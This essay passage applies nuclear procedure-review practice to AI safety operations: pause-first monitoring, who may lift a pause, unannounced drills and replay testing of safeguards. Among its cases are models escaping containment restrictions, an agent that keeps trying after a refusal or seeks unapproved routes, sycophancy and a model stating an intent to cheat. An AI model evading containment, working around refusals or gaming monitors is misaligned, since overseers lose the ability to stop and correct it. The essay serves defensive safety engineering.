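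The person who added the step probably did so because false alarms interrupt useful work, and staff who see too many of them start to distrust the monitor. The team can keep most of the step's benefit by having the software pause the agent first and a person then decide whether it may continue. A false alarm then leaves the agent idle for 6 or 20 minutes, and a real alarm still stops it after about 23 calls.

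Adding a manual step can also change what happens when staff are undecided. Under the 30-minute rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who are still in doubt at the deadline are expected to pause the activity. If the runbook said "confirm that the alert is real before pausing", an undecided team would leave the agent running. Timing a drill in which the evidence was clear might not reveal this difference, because both versions could take equally long.

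Pausing first can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, much as a late pump stop combined the disadvantages of the two safer options. A stop order may also leave some of the agent's work running. CIOL reports that the underlying research process can keep running after Control Room withdraws its permission, although it gets no more output from the model. If the agent has already launched a long command, somebody may need to end the command separately. The runbook should specify who does this and which tasks need a safe stopping point.

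The choice of who may lift a pause can also weaken a safeguard. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who can examine the session and let it continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished. For a serious alert, the decision would be safer with someone who has no stake in the result.

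### How long a real decision took

OpenAI disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its models got past restrictions meant to contain them. Its response to one in September shows how long a run can continue after an alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand, which is enough time for the invented agent to make 6,000 calls.

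Nobody had added a confirmation step in this case. OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, attributes the problem to the failed automatic stop, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect an automatic system to act may assume nothing is wrong if it does not. A runbook can prevent this by requiring them to order the stop themselves if the automatic one has not happened within, say, a minute. The delay led OpenAI to revise its intervention procedures, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

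Control Room addresses the mechanical part of this failure because it does not rely on the research job to shut itself down. It helps less with the confusion, since a person or another system must still send the order. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent measurements of the system's performance, or said how often staff have used it and how many of the stops were false alarms.

### Screening edits and timing the people on call

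An AI team can adapt the graded review that suits nuclear procedures by setting criteria that fit its own interventions. The table shows one possible way to divide interventions between levels of review.

| Intervention | A quick check by a colleague may be enough if it | It needs a full review if it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Corrects a date or a product name | Tells the model how to treat a topic or a kind of user |
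| Filter exemption | Covers one vetted account and one filter, and expires soon | Covers a whole group, several filters or an open-ended period |
| Human check | Comes after an automatic pause | Comes before one, or changes what happens when nobody answers |
| Rollback or restart | Restores a complete, recorded configuration | Combines parts from different versions |

During an emergency, staff can act first and do the full review within a day or two. They should still record the change immediately, because a prompt edited during an incident is easily forgotten afterwards. Automatic expiry suits exemptions better than emergency prompt edits, which are safer with a review deadline because removing them without warning could bring back the original problem.

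Raj reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. When staff stop a job, they can therefore find its safety case and check whether the alert contradicts it. They could catch runbook edits this way only if the safety case also named the response steps and times it relies on.

Drills should be unannounced and should use the people who are on call, during their on-call hours. An engineer at a desk may confirm an alert in 6 minutes, while one who has to wake up, log in and read an unfamiliar trace takes 20, and the safety case has to hold for both. The clock should run from the alert until the agent can no longer act. In September, a drill that stopped the clock when somebody acknowledged the alert would have recorded a response time of 3 minutes.

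These times can go out of date even if nobody edits the runbook. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. If a new version reveals less of its reasoning, the person on call may need longer to judge the same kind of alert. The team should therefore repeat its drills after a model update as well as after a runbook edit.

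### Retesting after the safeguards change

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model gives a fuller example of retesting. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long tasks, and built the monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on.

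The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since.

A replay is weaker evidence than a repeated test on a pump, because the model may not do the same thing twice. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that it could not recreate the original situations perfectly. If a model repeats a bad action in 30 per cent of replays, five replays in a row will pass without the action about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), even if the new safeguard does nothing. Testers can deal with this by running each situation many times, with and without the safeguard, and counting only the runs in which the model tried the action.

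OpenAI said that the first version of its safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it had kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is sensible, but every adjustment moves the system further from the version used in the replays. A monitor may interrupt less often because it recognises harmless behaviour better, or because it has become less sensitive to everything. To tell which, the team has to rerun the replays after each adjustment and compare the results with those of both the first version and the previous one.

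### Where AI systems differ from reactors

A nuclear plant can spend weeks reviewing a procedure step because the equipment will be much the same when the review ends. AI systems change faster. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it reached ChatGPT, and each update could combine many smaller adjustments. If every change to a prompt or runbook took as long to review as a nuclear procedure, the system would often change before the review was finished. AI teams therefore have to automate much of the checking and save human reviewers for changes that affect a credited action.

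OpenAI's design for Control Room suggests another way to cope with frequent releases. The company considered research workloads unsuitable for critical protections because they are decentralised and their code changes often, so it put the stop in the software that runs the models, which has fewer and more uniform parts. Other developers could place the actions their safety cases rely on in the part of the system that changes least. This doesn't help with the human part of a response, which depends on staff rotas and runbooks that change all the time.

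The effects of a change are harder to predict in an AI system than in a reactor. The reactor manufacturers could calculate how the core would respond to a pump stop at 350 seconds because they had equations for steam, water and heat. Nobody has comparable equations for the effect of a new sentence in a prompt. OpenAI says AI safety cases are hard to make rigorous because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. Developers also cannot assume that a small edit has a small effect, or that a prompt halfway between two safe ones is safe. A bounding analysis of prompts would need a reason to think that one prompt was the worst, and it is not clear what that reason would be.

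Many of an AI developer's trials are cheap, which is a large advantage. Running 299 trials with a crew and a valve is impractical, but a team can run that many test conversations automatically before releasing a prompt edit. The results apply only to the kinds of conversation tested. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o generally gave good results because none measured sycophancy. Trials of an on-call engineer confirming an alert are also as slow and expensive as trials at a nuclear plant.

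The least familiar difficulty for a nuclear engineer is that an AI system may respond to the intervention, whereas a pump stays off after an operator switches it off. According to OpenAI, its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. Users who learn what a filter blocks may also reword their requests, and an attacker who learns that some accounts are exempt has a reason to target those accounts.

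Reviewers usually judge a new manual step by asking whether it works and what happens if somebody omits it. With a persistent agent, they also have to ask what the agent does next. If a new approval step blocks one action, the agent may look for a route that needs no approval, and each of its later actions may seem harmless when a person reviews it in isolation. OpenAI built its new monitor to examine the whole sequence for this reason. It has also argued that safeguards need to operate as fast as the agents, which a person approving actions one at a time cannot do.

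Tests of an intervention should continue after it appears to have succeeded. A drill that ends when the agent receives a refusal shows only that the refusal arrived. The testers could let the agent continue for a few hundred more actions in an isolated copy of the system, and check whether it accepts the refusal, asks the user for help or looks for another way to do what was refused.
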